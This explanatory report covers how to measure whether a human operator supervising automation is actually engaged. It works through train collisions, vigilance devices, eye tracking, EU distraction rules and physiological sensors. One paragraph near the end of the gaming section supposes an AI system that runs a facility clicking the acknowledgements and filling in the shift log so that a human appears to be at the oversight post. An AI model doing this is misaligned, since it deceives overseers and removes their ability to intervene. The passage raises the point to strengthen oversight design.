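# How to measure whether a human operator is engaged and able to take control

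## What engagement is and why presence does not show it

Many automated systems have a human operator whose job is to step in when the automation fails, such as the driver of a car that steers itself, the engineer of a freight train, or the technician in the control room of a chemical plant. Safety rules often require an operator, and an inspector or employer then has to find out whether that person is doing the job. Engagement means following the situation well enough to notice a problem, understand it and act in time. Nobody can observe engagement directly. Most equipment records a presence signal, such as a held pedal or a pressed button, which shows only that someone, or something, is at the controls.

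### The collision at Hoxie

At 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train ran into a northbound one at Hoxie, Arkansas, where two main tracks narrow to one. The collision killed the southbound train's engineer and conductor and seriously injured the northbound crew. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* lists three signals the southbound train had passed: a flashing yellow (prepare to stop at the second signal), a yellow (prepare to stop) and a red. The train was still going 45 mph. A little earlier, the conductor of a work train had watched it go by, radioed that all looked well, and got no reply.

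The locomotive had an alerter, the American name for a vigilance device, which requires the engineer to respond at intervals and stops the train if no response comes. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016), the alerter on this train gave ten seconds of warning lights, then ten of lights and sound, and then applied the brakes. Ordinary control actions, including sounding the horn, reset its timer. But the locomotive also had a horn sequencer. One push on a foot pedal started the long-long-short-long pattern for road crossings, which repeated until a second push. Every blast reset the alerter, although a person had started only the first. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, explained in ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015) that the alerters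 had responded to automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

The Federal Railroad Administration's safety advisory *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reconstructs the last minutes before the crash from the recorder on the second locomotive, because the crash destroyed the one in front. The sequencer started 4 minutes and 53 seconds before impact and ran for just over four minutes, until someone switched it off. At 45 mph the alerter could sound only after 53 seconds without input, so there was not enough time left for it to sound before impact.

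The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* found that both crew members had fallen asleep because of the engineer's inadequately treated sleep apnea, the conductor's irregular schedule and the hour of the night. The contributing factors it listed included the sequencer, which had "negated" the alerter, and the lack of a working positive train control system, which would have prevented the accident.

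It is harder to say how much the silent alerter mattered. The Federal Railroad Administration counted two intervals in which an alarm could have sounded, while the Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash* reports that the NTSB told railroads a differently wired horn would have allowed at least three warnings. The Federal Railroad Administration could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision, and could not rule out that the engineer was also resetting the alerter by hand. The two agencies also disagree about whether the crew was tired. Using work histories and a fatigue model, the Federal Railroad Administration judged fatigue "not probable" for either man. Although the alerter was there to check that the engineer was awake, investigators had to argue whether he had been from rosters and a sleep disorder.

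Union Pacific rewired the locomotives, and federal rules now require direct action by the engineer to reset an alerter. It is useful to know that a reset came from a person, but this doesn't show that the person is engaged. The push that switched off the sequencer also came from a person, and that crew had just run past a yellow signal without slowing.

### Six things a rule may want to know

A rule that requires "human supervision" may mean any of six things: that the operator is present, is awake, is looking at the right place, understands what is there, can act in time, or is both willing and authorised to act. These are easy to confuse, so it helps to follow one imaginary operator through all six.

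An operator works nights at an automated chemical plant. A pump that cools a reactor is slowly wearing out. The control software compensates by opening a valve wider, which keeps the temperature on the main display steady. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature will climb.

A badge record and an active session can show that an operator is present, but the log would look the same if she had fallen asleep after signing in. Pressing a button every few minutes would show that she is awake, but she could do that with one hand while holding a phone in the other. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) considered train-cab devices as a possible model for cars and concluded that they repeatedly confirm responsiveness but do not detect inattention.

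Even if she puts the phone away and watches the temperature trace, her thoughts may still be elsewhere. Accident researchers call this "looked but failed to see" when a driver looks towards another road user but never becomes aware of them. Carsten and colleagues note that mental load and mind-wandering both narrow the gaze to a fixed stare ahead, which makes it hard to judge attention from where someone is looking. She may also study the trace carefully, find it steady, and conclude that the cooling is working, even though the valve position, shown two screens away, is evidence that it isn't.

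Even if the operator works out what is wrong with the reactor, she may not act in time. The valve may reach its limit in four minutes when starting the standby pump by hand takes ten. Or starting the pump may take three minutes for someone in practice, but she last did it in training. She may have the time and the skill, but site rules reserve an emergency shutdown for a shift manager who isn't answering the phone. Or the rules may allow her to shut down the reactor, but she remembers what happened to the last colleague who did so for a false alarm, and waits for one more reading.

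These six items can be met out of order. She can hold full authority while asleep, and she can learn what is wrong from an alarm heard in the corridor before she has looked at anything. But evidence for an earlier item never establishes a later one. The measures that are easy to collect continuously also mostly cover the early items, because presence can be recorded without anyone having to act, whereas the ability to act in time can be observed only when somebody has to. Anyone who writes or judges a test of supervision should be able to name which of the six it covers.

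### Situation awareness

Researchers study looking and understanding, the middle items on that list, as situation awareness. The standard definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, whose short version is "knowing what is going on". *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) quotes her longer version, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the surroundings within some span of time and space, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting their state into the near future.

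At the plant, level 1 is noticing that the valve stands at 85 percent while the temperature is flat. Level 2 is realising that the valve is masking a weak pump. Level 3 is foreseeing that the valve will run out of travel in four minutes. An operator who reaches the first two levels can still fail at the third by assuming that the weak pump will last until morning.

Bakdash and colleagues report that some researchers find the concept vague, possibly circular, and tied to performance in a way that no result could refute. Endsley has answered these critics. The concept is circular if the only sign that an operator had good awareness is that she handled the fault well, because awareness then explains nothing about how she handled it. Measuring awareness separately from the outcome avoids this problem and lets researchers test whether the two are correlated. Even a perfect awareness score would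 not cover the last two items on the list, since an operator can foresee what will happen and still lack the time or authority to prevent it.

Awareness can also be lost within seconds. On August 9, 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train failed to stop at the end of a siding near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train, killing three people. In the NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991), the surviving engineer testified that he had seen the signal ahead and called it out to his conductor as "all stop", and the conductor had repeated it back. The next thing he remembered was the other train's headlight. He supposed that he had nodded off. If an examiner had asked him about the signal as he called it out, he would have answered correctly.

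His handling of the train gave a better clue. The recorder shows that he let the speed fall well below the siding's limit and then needed full throttle to recover it. This was unusual for him, and the NTSB took it as a sign that he was struggling to stay awake before he entered the siding.

### Why watching reliable automation wears attention down

The evidence suggests that such lapses come mostly from the task rather than from a lack of discipline. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied radar operators and found that people who watch for rare signals get worse at catching them as the watch goes on. Later work, which *Underload on the Road* (2021) reviews for partially automated driving, found that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. It is most likely when the watch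 is long, the task demands little and the signals are rare.

Good automation creates all three conditions. The same review cites an analysis of one automated car on real roads whose driver had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that is once every two and a half to four hours or so, and the driver will usually be long past the initial decline by then.

There are two current explanations for the decline in attention. One is passive fatigue, in which holding attention on an undemanding task uses up the capacity to attend. The other is mind-wandering, in which attention drifts from the task to the person's own thoughts, perhaps to ward off boredom. These explanations are less settled than the decline itself, because much of the research on causes comes from manual driving, and the studies of automated driving are mostly simulator experiments, many with a few dozen participants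 or fewer.

Carsten and colleagues cite studies in which drivers of cars with assisted steering and speed control looked at the road less even when they had nothing else to do. Drivers also fill the time with other activities. In one on-road study of a Volvo system, they handled their phones more than when driving manually, and more of them took their hands off the wheel the longer they used the system. Several studies found that experienced users of such systems took up more distractions, apparently because they had come to rely on the automation.

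Skill probably declines for a simpler reason. An operator who takes over only when the automation fails gets little practice at manual control, and gets it on the hardest cases. Improving the automation can therefore leave the operator less able to help. It also follows that a test in the first ten minutes of a shift measures the operator close to her best.

### The terms of measurement

Nobody can observe engagement directly, so every test relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as button presses, gaze direction, answers to questions or faults caught.

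Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same person. Validity is how well it tracks what it is meant to track, which here is performance when intervention is needed. The Hoxie alerter was reliable but not valid, because the automatic horn reset it every time, whether the crew was asleep or awake. A measure must be reliable to be valid, since one that gives the same operator in the same state a high score on Monday and a low one on Tuesday cannot track her performance well.

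Researchers usually express validity as a correlation between scores and performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation depends on which results they include. One published estimate for situation awareness left out every result that was neither statistically significant nor close to it. Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the estimate and found that the omission had made the relation look considerably stronger than it was.

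When an operator's job is to catch problems, two more numbers describe how well she does it. The hit rate is the share of real problems she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases she flags by mistake. Suppose a plant's displays show 20 real faults and 180 harmless fluctuations in one month. An operator who flags 16 of the faults and 9 of the fluctuations has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A colleague who flags every fault and fluctuation scores 100 percent on both without needing to understand any of the displays, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is also unreliable when there are few faults. With 20 faults, one more miss lowers it by five points, and a well-run plant may not have 20 real faults in a year.

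The same two numbers apply to a device that monitors the operator. Such a device should flag periods of disengagement, and a false alarm is a warning to an operator who was paying attention.

### Gaming, by operators and by employers

Gaming means satisfying a measure of engagement without being engaged, whether on purpose or by habit. Many assisted-steering systems detect hands by the slight resistance they put on the wheel, and Carsten and colleagues describe drivers who deliberately supply that resistance with their lap or with an object such as a ball fixed to the wheel. Privacy glasses, which are easy to buy online, defeat eye tracking. Railway engineers also defeated early alerters because, according to the NTSB, the devices were intrusive or got in the way of their duties.

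An operator can also respond out of habit, which is harder to guard against than deliberate cheating. The alerter at Sugar Valley was working. Enough time passed after the engineer's last throttle movement for it to go off, yet it did not stop the train, so the investigators inferred that he had reset it. Donald Tepas, a sleep researcher, had told the NTSB at an earlier hearing that sleepers can distinguish sounds and lights and can respond by reflex to a signal they know well. The alerter's warning light was bright enough to perceive through closed eyelids. The NTSB concluded that the engineer could have cancelled the alarm in his sleep, though no recording confirms that he did. It urged the industry to look into alerters that require a cognitive response. In general, the more often a person has given the same response to the same prompt, the less thought it takes and the weaker it is as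 evidence of engagement.

Hoxie fits neither description. The sequencer came wired that way from the factory on a series of 40 locomotives, and there is no evidence that anyone on the crew meant to use it to silence the alerter.

Employers also have to satisfy the measures that regulators and insurers apply to them. Norfolk Southern's operating rules made all four crew members of train 188 responsible for observing signals and, if necessary, for stopping the train. According to the NTSB, the company's enforcement officer had no way to tell whether they did. On paper, four people were watching that signal, but the two in the second locomotive testified that they never saw it. This could have happened without anyone at the company intending it, because a rule that no one checks becomes a formality. An employer can also deliberately make its supervision look better than it is by announcing the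 date of a drill, rostering the best operator for it, or reporting login times as hours of supervision.

The people responsible for the result also have an interest in where the pass mark is set. Carsten and colleagues report that in European talks on distraction warnings for cars, manufacturers pressed for warnings to come only after a driver had looked away for more than three seconds, although the reviewers thought three preferable. The manufacturers had a reason, since drivers tend to switch off systems that annoy them, and truck drivers had found a two-second limit irritating. But a later warning also means fewer warnings, so a driver's record improves even if their behaviour stays the same. Better sensors can stop drivers from fooling the system with a ball on the steering wheel, and varied prompts can stop them from responding by reflex, but the only real protection against an employer's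 choice of test is to have someone else choose it.

One proposed safeguard for facilities run by AI systems is a required human post, in which a person on site, or reviewing the AI agents' work, has the power to stop it. This safeguard works only if the person could in fact intervene, which requires all six items on the list, not just the first. On the Hoxie locomotive, a simple horn circuit produced the signals that were taken to show a human was present. An AI system that operates a facility's software may likewise be able to click the acknowledgements and fill in the shift log, perhaps because someone let it do so for convenience. A presence signal that passes through software under the AI's control is therefore weak evidence that anyone is at the post.

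## Tracking the eyes and other signals from the body

A camera aimed at an operator's face can record roughly where she is looking for a whole shift without interrupting her, which a held pedal or a pressed button cannot do. Sensors on the chest or scalp also work continuously, and researchers have tried to infer from them how much of the situation she is taking in. Gaze is good evidence of where an operator looks but weaker evidence that she understands what is there, and much of the research concerns the difference between looking and understanding.

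### From a camera image to a direction of gaze

Most eye trackers shine near-infrared light, which people cannot see, on the face and photograph it many times a second. Software finds the face in each picture and works out which way the head is pointing. It then locates the pupils and the lamp's small, bright reflection on the front of each eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts in the picture while the reflection hardly moves, so the distance between them indicates how far the eye has turned.

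Eyes differ in shape, so the software needs calibration. In a laboratory, the participant looks at several marked points in turn, and the software stores the gap that goes with each direction. It can then project a line from the eye and use a geometric model of the cabin or control desk to find which object the line meets. This procedure is impractical for every driver, so a car's system calibrates itself during ordinary driving. Carsten and colleagues explain that the camera most often sits behind the steering wheel, and that when it loses the eyes, the system may estimate gaze from head position. This is less precise, because people often move their eyes without turning their head.

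### From gaze to a score

An eye tracker produces a long list of gaze directions. To interpret them, an analyst divides the surroundings into regions of interest, such as the windscreen, each mirror and the instrument panel. A glance at a region lasts from the moment the gaze starts moving towards it until the gaze leaves it.

The same glances can produce quite different scores depending on the measure. Suppose one driver looks down at a screen four times in a minute, for 1.5 seconds each time, and another looks down once for six seconds. Both had their eyes on the road for 90 percent of the minute. But at 100 km/h the second driver travelled 167 metres without looking, while the first never travelled more than 42 metres at a time. A limit on the length of a single glance flags the second driver but misses someone who looks down briefly and constantly. To detect that pattern, an analyst has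 to add up the time spent looking away over a longer window.

Researchers also use percent road centre, the share of time that a driver's gaze stays within a small circle (about eight degrees in radius) around the middle of the road ahead. A low value suggests that the driver is distracted, but a very high value may mean that the driver is staring ahead while their mind wanders. The passing range for this measure therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

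The pictures also show the eyelids. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time, over a minute or more, that the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. It captures slow, drooping closures and largely excludes blinks. If such a record had survived the crash at Hoxie, it might have settled whether the crew was asleep.

### The EU's distraction warning

The EU has required a gaze-based distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) contain the technical rules. In March 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted a regulation based on them, *Proposal for a new type-approval regulation* (2026).

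The EU rule divides the car's interior into areas as seen from a fixed point where a driver's eyes would normally be. The area that triggers warnings is the one more than 30 degrees below that point, which takes in the driver's lap, the footwells and much of the centre console. By default it leaves out the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. Looking down into this area sets off a warning after the following times:

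| Speed | Longest gaze before a warning | In difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 20 km/h or more, but below 50 | 6 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The warning must include a light or message plus a sound or a vibration. The system may take up to a minute of driving to calibrate. A brief eye movement out of the area and back must not restart the timer. Each manufacturer sets the time limit for such a movement, which must be at least 50 milliseconds.

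The 3.5-second limit at higher speeds is half a second longer than Carsten and colleagues had preferred. Under the six-second limit at lower speeds, a car at 49 km/h travels 82 metres before its driver hears a warning, compared with 49 metres for a car at 50 km/h. While the rule was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected to the six-second limit because lower speeds are typical of towns, where people walk and cycle. ETSC's *Mandatory distraction warning systems won't detect most important types of distraction* links glances of more than two seconds away from the windscreen to a doubled risk of collision.

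The rule covers only long, uninterrupted looks downwards. A driver who stares out of a side window does not trigger the required warning. Warnings for wandering thoughts are optional, and according to Carsten and colleagues, manufacturers told the Commission's working group that current technology could not detect the narrowed gaze that goes with such thoughts. Drivers can switch the required warning off, though it comes back on when they next start the car. The car may also switch it off automatically while assisted steering and speed control are running, if that assistance has its own appropriate driver monitor. The limits in the table may therefore not apply to a driver who is supervising automation.

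Before approving a car model, inspectors spot-check it. At least one test driver looks at several points in the car, including each knee, the passenger's footwell, the gear shifter and the infotainment display, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. The driver keeps looking until the warning comes or is at least three seconds overdue. The inspectors allow half a second for measurement error. If no warning comes, they repeat the test for that point up to twice. The system fails only if it misses the same point all three times. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard.

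The spot check counts missing warnings but not false ones, although the rule requires manufacturers to keep false warnings to a minimum. A pass means the system can detect when a cooperative driver with an unobstructed face stares at a known spot. Evidence about other faces and conditions has to come from the manufacturer's own trials, whose results go into a file for the approval authority. Anyone relying on such a system for a particular workforce should ask for that file.

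### Were the eyes on the right item?

All the scores so far depend on whether the operator is looking at the scene in general, so the chemical plant operator would score well even while she studied the wrong display. A more demanding score combines the gaze record with a record of what changed on the displays and when.

Suppose two operators watch the same plant for an hour, and an engineer has listed in advance five changes that matter. This table shows how long each operator took to look at the relevant display after each change.

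| Change | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rises slightly | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| Cooling valve passes 70 percent | 140 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Pump vibration increases | never | 25 seconds |
| Temperature falls back | 2 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Cooling valve passes 85 percent | 95 seconds | 5 seconds |

If a look counts only within ten seconds, the first operator scores 40 percent (two out of five) and the second 80 percent (four out of five). Yet the first had her eyes on the screens for 96 percent of the hour, and the second for only 78 percent because he kept getting up to check a logbook. With a two-minute window, the scores would be 60 and 100 percent. The examiner should set the window beforehand, based on how quickly someone would have to act.

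de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, tested a score of this kind on 86 university students. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials, whose pointers swung about at different speeds, and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. A crossing counted as looked at if the student's gaze fell within a square around that dial at any time from half a second before the crossing to half a second after it. It counted as caught if the student pressed the bar within the same second.

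The students caught 60.8 percent of the crossings they looked at and 28.4 percent of those they didn't look at. For single crossings, the correlation between looking and catching was 0.31. Across students, it was 0.78, so students who looked at more crossings also tended to catch more. The second correlation is much higher because each student's score averages about 600 crossings, which largely evens out luck.

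The published counts can be used to work out what 0.31 would mean for an alarm that sounded whenever a student failed to look at a crossing. It would have sounded for 49 percent of the crossings that students missed and, wrongly, for 20 percent of those they caught. It would have stayed silent for the other half of the missed crossings, because the student had looked at the dial and still not responded. A score like this can support a judgement about someone's scanning over a long session, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether she noticed a particular event. De Winter and colleagues also thought there might be too many errors for real-time feedback.

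Even the figure of 0.78 probably overstates how well the method works. Participants had to do little more than see a crossing to detect it, whereas a plant operator has to interpret what she sees. The gaze scores and the detection scores also came from the same minutes, so the experiment does not show that gaze predicts later performance. A smaller flaw is that crossings came about once a second and participants used one key for all six dials, so some of the 28.4 percent were presumably presses meant for a different dial.

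After each video the screen went blank and the students drew the pointers' positions from memory, which is a simple freeze probe. They put 57.7 percent of the pointers on the correct side of the threshold, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing, and these scores correlated only 0.20 with detection. But the dials had no meaning that could help the students remember them, and researchers disagree about how well freeze probes perform in realistic work.

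Such scores are also hard to use at work because somebody has to decide what the operator should have looked at. This is easy with dials but harder on a road. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a moped rider about to pass a parked sports car that has a driver inside and its front wheels turned outwards. An alert rider looks at that car before it moves, but software could score the rider for this only if it had also detected the turned wheels as a warning sign.

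### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

Looking at the right object at the right moment may still not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. The crash figures cover the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2020) later analysed those two experiments in more detail.

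Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver in the back seat was ready to take over. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour, and the automation was highly reliable. The participants knew that they had to supervise it and could steer or brake at any time. Sixteen had read instructions and 60 had attended classroom training, and the experimenters had explained that the system had limitations, for example with objects in the lane.

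An experimenter in the back seat watched the driver's face on video. If the driver looked away from the road for a long time or repeatedly, the experimenter triggered a message on the instrument panel telling the driver to look ahead. If the driver ignored it, the experimenter followed with stronger reminders, such as a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel.

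At the end of the half hour there was an obstacle in the lane, either a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. Drivers could first see it as they came over a crest about 206 metres away, 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it again, and swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

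Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some did nothing, and by impact a third of those who crashed had not put a hand on the wheel and nearly half had not started to steer.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. In the third experiment, where Pipkorn and colleagues could compare equal groups, drivers with the requirement did not steer any earlier. Drivers hit the inflatable car (8 of 30) and the garbage bag (13 of 46) at similar rates, so the crashes did not happen simply because drivers judged the bag to be harmless.

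The drivers' expectations of the car made more difference. All 21 who crashed reported high trust that the automation would handle the obstacle, as did 25 who avoided it. None of the 26 with low trust crashed. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions. The drivers answered these questions afterwards, so the crash may have affected what they remembered. Even so, the most likely explanation is that many of them saw the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it.

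Victor and colleagues concluded that a key part of engagement is understanding the need to act. Nearly all the drivers, including those who crashed, would have passed a test that scored their gaze in those last seconds. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) found that drivers started to act on hazards significantly later with hands-off assistance than in manual driving, although there was no convincing evidence that they took longer to look at them.

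Gaze can still be useful. All 76 drivers were subject to the reminders, so we cannot tell from the experiments how many more would have crashed without them. Gaze from the preceding half hour also contained clues to who would crash. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined 54 of the drivers and found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking little at the road ahead, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated, and taking a long time to look up after a reminder. An algorithm that combined all three was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. The researchers developed it from these 54 drivers, so it still needs to be tested on others. But it suggests that an examiner learns more from half an hour of gaze than from the final seconds, and more from how quickly someone reacts to a reminder than from the fact that she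 eventually does.

The results are also limited evidence about driving on real roads. There was no other traffic, the drivers knew they were in an experiment, and an experimenter sat behind them. These conditions could have made them more careful than usual, or more confident that nobody would let them get hurt.

### Heart rate, brain waves and blood oxygen

Heart and brain signals, which may seem a more direct way to measure understanding than eye tracking, each respond to something different. The heart beats faster with effort, stress and physical movement. Heart rate variability, the slight variation in the time between beats, changes with mental effort and fatigue.

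Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. These rhythms change within a fraction of a second. Slow rhythms tend to strengthen as people get drowsy, so researchers often calculate an engagement index by dividing the strength of the faster rhythms by that of the slower ones. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. Active regions receive more oxygenated blood, but only after several seconds.

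*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that compared a body signal with a direct measure of situation awareness, such as answers to freeze probes or the operator's own ratings. Eye movements were the most common signal, and some measures of them correlated with the direct scores. The evidence for heart measures was mixed. There were too few EEG studies for strong conclusions, though their results were consistently positive. The direct measures are themselves proxies, so a good correlation with them does not by itself show that a signal predicts what the operator will do when the automation fails.

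Newer experiments also favour EEG. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24 during a computer exercise that combines several pilot-like tasks. The EEG engagement index predicted situation awareness even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. The fNIRS signal was related to performance but not to awareness.

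When participants only monitored automation, their awareness scores were about half as high as when they did the work themselves. EEG could distinguish monitoring from active work with 76 percent accuracy. But three of the four conditions were active, so unless the researchers balanced the data, always answering "active" would have been right about 75 percent of the time.

Shen (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, made that comparison explicitly. Thirty-one people did a version of the same exercise, and freeze probes established whether their awareness was high or low. For perception and comprehension, a combination of sensors did better than always giving the same answer, with EEG contributing most and eye tracking next. For the third level, predicting what comes next, it did not do significantly better.

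Measuring the brain's response at the moment the eyes settle on something is a promising approach, because it might show whether a person has taken in what they are looking at. *An Eye-Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique* (2024) reports that a neural network using such signals predicted drivers' situation awareness with 88 percent accuracy. An operator would have to wear electrodes as well as an eye tracker, which may be acceptable in a training simulator but is a lot to ask on every shift.

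Other studies show how easily a measurement can be described as capturing more than it does. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator watch videos, or read news and send messages, until the car asked them to take over. They combined pupil size and the durations of the eyes' jumps and pauses, all from the five seconds before each request, into a score related to situation awareness. The score was associated with how soon drivers pressed the takeover button, and a model that included it classified reaction times with an accuracy of 0.818.

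However, none of its three components records what the driver was looking at. The test set was a fifth of the 108 trials, or about 22, so the accuracy amounts to roughly 18 correct answers. Wan and colleagues also split the trials at random, so the same driver could appear in both the training and test data. Finally, pressing a button promptly is only the first step in taking control.

The railway evidence is about fatigue. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) had 14 professional drivers complete three automated runs in a German train simulator. The drivers' only duties were to operate a dead man's handle, a vigilance device, and to sound the horn at objects on the track. During the second run, they also did a tiring 55-minute memory task. The researchers compared the third run with the first on eight measures, including heart rate variability,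 breathing, blinks, EEG and reaction times.

Only heart rate variability changed significantly. Drivers' blinks became longer, they felt sleepier and they missed more prompts from the dead man's handle, but with 14 people even these large differences could have been due to chance. Bosch and colleagues had predicted that heart rate variability would rise with fatigue and reported that it was lower in the third run, but they also wrote that every measure had moved in the expected direction. These statements cannot all be correct, so an inspector could not use the study to decide whether a rise or a fall in variability should cause concern.

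Even a perfect fatigue detector would not show whether the operator understands what the plant is doing, because it measures only arousal. An operator working hard on the wrong diagnosis may have the same heart and brain signals as one working on the right diagnosis, and an experienced operator who understands the fault at once may look almost bored. Very low arousal is a good reason to doubt that someone is following the situation, since a person who is nearly asleep is unlikely to be. High arousal is much weaker evidence that someone is following it, because a frightened or confused operator is aroused too.

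### Light, glasses, calibration and empty stares

Some errors begin with the camera. Carsten and colleagues list unreliable calibration, a steering wheel that blocks its view, sunglasses, and bright sunlight shining into the lens.

The first problem is missing data. Even in a simulator, Wan and colleagues could use only 108 of their 168 trials, partly because of signal loss and incomplete eye recordings. In the driving experiment *Adaptive automation* (2018), the tracker sometimes lost the driver's eyes, more often with some drivers than with others. The designer of a monitor has to decide how the software should treat these gaps. If it counts them as looking away, an attentive operator whose glasses reflect the light will get repeated false alarms. If it counts them as looking ahead, it will miss real inattention in the same person. Waiting a second or two before reacting filters out the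 gaps caused by blinks but delays every genuine warning.

The tracker can also record a shifted gaze point, which is harder to notice because the data look complete. An error of five degrees moves the gaze point by about six centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. This hardly matters for deciding whether the operator is facing the screens, but it can matter a great deal for deciding which of two neighbouring readings she checked. The more informative scores are therefore more vulnerable to this error. A simple precaution is to have the operator look at a few known points at the start and end of the session, and to discard the record if the tracker places them wrongly.

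People can also satisfy an accurate tracker without paying attention, often with no intent to deceive. Warnings may encourage this. An operator who hears a chime each time she looks down will learn to keep her eyes up, much as the engineer at Sugar Valley had apparently learned to cancel an alarm without waking. Body signals have the same problem, because coffee, a brisk walk or an argument on the phone can raise arousal without improving her knowledge of the plant.

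Operators can also deceive the tracker deliberately, for example by wearing privacy glasses. Better cameras may reduce this, and a monitor that reports when it has lost the eyes, instead of assuming the operator is attentive, at least makes the problem visible. The European Commission forbids distraction warning systems in cars from identifying the driver, for privacy reasons, so their output cannot show whose eyes were on the road. An employer who uses gaze records as evidence about a named operator needs other proof of who was in the seat, and should report how much of each operator's session the tracker captured.

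## Timing responses to prompts

A prompt interrupts the operator, but it shows whether she responds and how long she takes, a delay researchers call latency. Railways have used prompts for decades to check that drivers are awake, and laboratories use them to estimate how much attention a person has to spare. In both uses, a person may respond out of habit, as the engineer at Sugar Valley apparently did.

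### How a vigilance device works

The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Report 07-108, express freight Train 720, track warrant overrun at Seddon* describes a vigilance device in a New Zealand freight locomotive that worked much like the alerter at Hoxie. After 50 seconds without input, a light came on. Ten seconds later a whistle sounded, and after another ten seconds the brakes stopped the train and an alarm went to the control centre by radio. The driver could restart the timer with a button or by using the throttle, brake or whistle, so the device did not interrupt a driver who was busy with the controls.

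The American rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lists similar controls that restart the timer: the throttle, the brakes, the horn and the bell. It also shortens the interval as the train speeds up. The number of seconds before the audible alarm is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. At 60 mph that is 40 seconds, and at 45 mph it is the 53 seconds that mattered at Hoxie. The train therefore covers about two-thirds of a mile between the last input and the alarm at any speed the formula covers. Below 20 mph the formula doesn't apply, and the interval is about two minutes.

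The rule also requires a test before departure, in which the timer runs out and the brakes come on. This test shows that the device works but doesn't measure the driver's engagement.

### Drivers who answered without attending

In 1997 two freight trains collided in New South Wales, Australia, and the inquiry blamed driver inattention. The crew had passed signals at danger but kept acknowledging the vigilance device until a collision was inevitable. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reviewed the device used on similar locomotives. A crew member had to press its button at least once every 60 seconds.

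They concluded that crews could operate the device largely automatically, without conscious attention, and they criticised the location and colour of its lights. Equipment that would prevent collisions by itself was not considered feasible across the state's network, so they recommended improvements to the device, which they expected to reduce but not remove the risk of a similar accident. We cannot estimate from a case study that began with one accident how often crews answer automatically, but the New Zealand incident shows in more detail how it can happen.

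At about 4 a.m. on May 12, 2007, the driver of a freight train was supposed to stop at Seddon and get permission to continue. He switched on his cab light, waved to the driver of a train waiting there, and carried on. Twenty-eight minutes and 15 kilometres later, a controller called him on the radio. He remembered nothing of the journey since Seddon. Doctors later diagnosed mild sleep apnoea, and a sleep researcher who examined the incident thought he had probably had several microsleeps, which are naps of a few seconds.

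In the hour and a half before Seddon, the device reached the whistle stage six times, and once or twice more afterwards. Each time the driver silenced it within seconds, so it never applied the brakes and nobody outside the cab knew. In between, he took his train over a winding mountain pass at the correct speeds, and the timer restarted whenever he moved the throttle or the brake. These resets spare a busy driver from interruptions, but they also kept the device quiet while this driver did not know where he was.

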